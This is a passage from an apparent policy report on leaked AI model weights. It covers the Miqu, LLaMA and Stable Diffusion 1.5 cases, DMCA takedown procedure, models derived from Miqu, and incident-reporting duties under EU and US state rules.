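Mensch used his own Hugging Face account to open a pull request titled "Might consider attribution", which asked the leaker to credit Mistral on the leaked model's page. A pull request is a proposed edit that the page's owner can accept or reject. Hugging Face's *Arthur Mensch*, the account's activity page, lists it as request number 10, opened by "arthurmensch", and another user's activity page on Hugging Face ties that request to the Miqu repository. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* incorrectly called it a comment.

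There is no sign that Mistral ever asked for removal. Hugging Face's log lists 15 requests between June 2022 and July 2024, none of them from Mistral. But the log is incomplete. Its index omits a Stability AI notice from 6 July 2023, around the time SDXL 0.9 leaked, although the notice is in the 2023 folder. A private email from Mistral might not appear there either. However, Mistral joked about the file under its chief executive's name, which a company that wanted it removed would be unlikely to do.

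The only known public request for removal came from a user, who argued in the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)* that leaving Miqu online would discourage companies from sharing models on the site. One person replied that any ethical concerns could be reported "to my download folder", and others promised to upload the model again or move it to torrents.

| Developer and model | Response | Effect on access | Side effects |
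|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Asked for removal, then withdrew | None | A public argument over ownership |
| Meta, LLaMA | Sent at least two notices | 403 GitHub repositories and some other pages; torrents continued | Users pointed each other to other copies |
| Mistral, Miqu | Confirmed the leak and asked for credit | None | Goodwill, but a weaker legal claim |
| OpenAI, Sora | Suspended every tester | Ended public use after about three hours | Innocent artists lost access |
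| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Contained the access after a tip | Ended it within 90 minutes | None reported |

Only the two companies that hosted their models ended the unauthorized use. When weights leak, promptly confirming it is nearly always worthwhile, since doing so has few downsides and people will probably identify the model anyway. Mistral's joking response was appropriate for a four-month-old model that the company had already improved on, but the same joke about a model that could help attack a power grid would suggest that the developer didn't care.

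Takedown is worth trying if the file is on one or two sites and few people have it, or if slowing its spread by even a few days would protect someone. A developer can request takedowns and still acknowledge the leak. Meta's takedown notices had little chance of containing LLaMA because the first came three days after a torrent appeared, but they may have kept some casual users away.

### What a host needs before it acts

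Most takedown requests rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law. Its safe harbour protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if the site removes material after a proper notice. According to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, keeping that protection is important to the site. The host therefore has a strong reason to comply and little reason to investigate who owns a model.

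A DMCA takedown notice must identify the work, give the exact addresses of the copies, and include the sender's signature and contact details. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorized to act for the owner. Under Hugging Face's policy as of May 2026, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, staff check that a notice meets the legal requirements and isn't abusive, then notify the uploader and disable the content.

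The formality of a takedown request matters. Stability's informal complaint about Stable Diffusion 1.5 led only to a warning on the model's page. When Slingshot AI sent a DMCA notice about another model, Hugging Face staff told the uploader that the platform was "required to remove access".

The uploader can then send a counter-notice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, this requires accepting the jurisdiction of a US federal court and agreeing to receive legal papers, which an anonymous leaker is unlikely to do. If the uploader does send one, the host must restore the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer has gone to court. A developer should therefore decide whether it would sue before sending a takedown notice.

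A lawsuit over leaked weights would raise the question of whether copyright covers them at all. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that facts, including data, generally have no copyright, and it advises people who are unsure to see a lawyer. If the leaker also posted the developer's code or documentation, the developer has a stronger copyright claim to those, because people wrote them. It can list them in the notice and send a separate letter about the trade secret in the weights. It shouldn't claim more than its lawyer can defend, since US law makes people liable for knowingly false notices. GitHub also publishes the notices it acts on, so the developer should expect people to read its notice.

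A host can also act under its own rules. In 2022 a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan, to Hugging Face. Delangue disapproved but was at first willing to leave it online if the uploader added warnings and turned off the interactive demonstration. Hugging Face has since written a content policy and is under pressure to enforce it. In July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) sent it a letter about sexual images made without people's consent, citing *Unmoderated By Design*, a study by the group AI Forensics. If a leaked model is dangerous, a complaint under the content policy may work better than a copyright complaint, because it doesn't depend on who owns the weights.

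### What people built on Miqu

On 30 January 2024, a day before Mensch confirmed the leak, a user called 152334H published a version converted from about five bits per weight to 16, according to Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024). Many later versions are based on it.

| Model | How its makers produced it | Where people could still get it |
|---|---|---|
| miqu-1-70b-sf | Converted to 16 bits | Featherless, a hosting service, June 2026 |
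| Senku 70B | Fine-tuned the converted copy | Hugging Face |
| miqu-1-103b | Enlarged the converted copy | Hugging Face, August 2026 |
| miquliz 120B | Merged Miqu with another 70-billion-parameter model | Hugging Face, August 2026 |
| MiquMaid 70B | Adapted Miqu | Hugging Face, June 2026 |
| Midnight-Miqu 70B v1.5 | Merged an earlier Miqu merge with a model called Tess | Puter, a hosting service, August 2026 |

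The improvements were modest. Senku's maker reported a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench in Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, compared with the 83.5 an early tester gave Miqu. Midnight-Miqu, a merge by sophosympatheia described in *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5*, stayed in use longer, for role-play and creative writing. Puter sells access to it through an API and openly describes it as built from leaked Mistral weights.

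Use had dwindled by 2026, when the enlarged copy had 28 downloads in a month and miquliz had five. A model that was remarkable in January 2024 is of little interest two and a half years later, and that loss of interest limits the harm from such a leak more than any takedown could.

The makers knew their legal position was doubtful. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* warns in capitals that the model has no licence. Hugging Face's *sophosympatheia Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0 GPTQ32G*, the page for an earlier Midnight-Miqu, limits all Miqu-derived models to personal use and adds that Mistral "has been cool about it so far". In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, however, wolfram denied that anyone could own weights produced by a machine.

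If Mistral changed its mind today, it would have to find each of these models separately. The merged files share no hash with the original, and a notice covers only the addresses it lists. GitHub could deal with 403 forks at once because it records which repository each fork came from. Merges made by different people aren't linked automatically, although some of their pages name the parent model. Mistral would have to write to each hosting service separately. It would also have to explain why it had tolerated the copies for so long.

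Announcing a removal in advance can prompt people to make more copies. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, and gave uploaders a short time before deleting them. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put them on Hugging Face, which held more than 5,000 of them according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A developer or host should therefore remove a model before announcing the removal.

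### The later life of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway's checkpoint, Stable Diffusion 1.5, became a standard base for other people's image tools. Hobbyists trained thousands of specialised models from it. ControlNet, a popular tool that lets users specify a pose or outline, first appeared in 2023 as an addition to version 1.5.

Criminals used the same family of models to make child sexual abuse imagery. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal under UK law. The charity identified Stable Diffusion as the offenders' main tool, since anyone can run it offline and retrain it on pictures of a particular child. The findings don't distinguish version 1.5 from other versions.

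Two months later, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, the source of the training images for Stable Diffusion 1.x, linked to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 where feasible, unless their makers had added safety measures.

Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion repositories from Hugging Face in late August 2024. It gave no detailed public reason, so outsiders can't tell whether the abuse findings caused the removal. The deletion broke software that fetched the model from Runway's page. Volunteers uploaded a copy to Hugging Face under a new account name, with the original licence, and people kept using it.

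Runway's release of version 1.5 may not have caused this abuse, since version 1.4 had already been public for two months. The two checkpoints are also similar. Both continued training from version 1.2 on the same selection of pictures, and the main difference was that 1.4 had 225,000 further steps and 1.5 had 595,000. Without 1.5, an offender could have retrained 1.4 in the same way, starting from a slightly worse model.

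The timing also supports this. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote their forum post about the misuse of Stable Diffusion while a new version was still expected. People were already making realistic pornography with it, and Reddit had banned several forums for sharing such images of people who hadn't consented. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew were most worried about fine-tuning on three to five pictures of one person, a technique that was already available.

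Runway's release may have made some difference, because a better base model attracts more tool-makers, whose tools also help offenders. If Runway had waited, some of that effort might have gone into the filtered version 2.0, although users who rejected 2.0 could have stayed with 1.4. Runway also published a checkpoint for inpainting (replacing part of an existing picture), and Casper and colleagues had singled out inpainting as a way to make abusive images of real people. Earlier versions could already inpaint, but less well. On this evidence, the August launch is much more responsible than the October one.

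### Whether leaks do more good than harm

People who welcome leaks point first to research by outsiders. Soon after LLaMA leaked, a programmer wrote a version of it called llama.cpp, which now runs many language models on ordinary computers. One commenter on the Miqu page claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the first LLaMA leak. Meta may well have learned from the leak how much demand there was, but it already favoured open research and could have released Llama 2 anyway. Some well-known work didn't need the leak, such as Stanford's Alpaca model, which researchers built with access that Meta had granted them.

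A leak helps competition less than an official release like Llama 2, which careful companies can also use. Careful companies won't build a product on weights they have no permission to use, so a leak mostly helps hobbyists and businesses that can tolerate the legal risk.

Wolfram also makes a moral argument that everyone should have access to these models because everyone's writing and pictures went into them, often without consent. That is a reason to ask all developers to publish their models, or to pay the people whose work they used. It doesn't justify letting one customer's employee decide which model to publish, or when, and it doesn't address cases where the model is dangerous.

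The case against leaks is that they take away the developer's chance to fix a model first. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, published by Senator Hawley's office, the senators argued that companies can update and control centralized models more effectively. They gave the example of a letter in which a scammer poses as someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to write but LLaMA wrote. OpenAI can quickly tighten ChatGPT's refusals, but Meta couldn't recall the copies of LLaMA shared by torrent.

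Before the leak, however, Meta had already sent the same model to approved researchers, so it could no longer fix those copies. Mistral had moved on from Miqu, and nobody has reported a serious flaw in it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the only documented case where the developer seems to have been working on a fix, and by then an unfixed version was public. The argument about lost fixes therefore applies mostly to future models. It is still the better argument for a model with dangerous abilities that no public model has, because even a few months' delay would give defenders time to prepare. Casper and colleagues similarly argued that delaying image generators lets regulation and safety work catch up, even if somebody would eventually have built the same thing.

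### Current duties to report

Three sets of rules mention weights, and each covers only very large models, with size measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Voluntary, supplements a binding law | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Usual size threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
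| Relevant incident | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Unauthorized access to, or exfiltration of, weights that results in death or bodily injury | Close to California's |
| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

Companies that have signed the EU's general-purpose AI code, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, update it at least every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign but is still subject to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents by harms such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a leak that has not yet caused such harm fits more easily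 under the code.

Signatories also promise to protect their models against "unauthorised releases", with an exemption for models less capable than one already available for download. A leaked model like Miqu would probably be exempt today.

SB 53 requires a report to California's Office of Emergency Services only after a leak has injured or killed someone, when a report can do little to contain the weights. The law's security requirement may matter more to developers that share models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by internal or external parties, and can be penalized for not following what they published. A developer that ignores its own rules when it sends weights to a customer could therefore break the law even if nobody is hurt.

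New York's legislature first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act. It counted theft or inadvertent release of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, as an incident if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act largely into line with California's definitions.

None of the leaks of weights by a recipient, proven or suspected, would have reached these thresholds. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that gives:

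6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

That is about one-eighteenth of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model, Miqu's starting point, took about 8.4 × 10^23, and Mistral would have had to train it on some 22 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. Stable Diffusion took even less computation. Llama 3.1 405B passed the threshold, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's count, but it leaked a year before the EU's duties began, and the leak may not have come through a partner.

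The two cases of hosted access are different because no weights leaked. OpenAI hasn't published Sora's training compute, and a three-hour protest that injured nobody would hardly count as a serious breach. Anthropic hasn't published the figure for Mythos Preview either, but the model is very probably above both thresholds. California's law was in force that April but would not have required a report, since Anthropic found no loss of weights and nobody is known to have been hurt. The EU code might have required one within five days of the tip, because the contractors' access was arguably a serious cybersecurity breach.

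Other deadlines may apply to the same incident. If personal data got out with the model, EU law generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. A company listed on a US stock exchange has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding it is material to investors. If the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, the developer should also tell the government's AI testing body on the first day, even if no law requires it, because the people who might have to defend against the model need warning before anyone is hurt.
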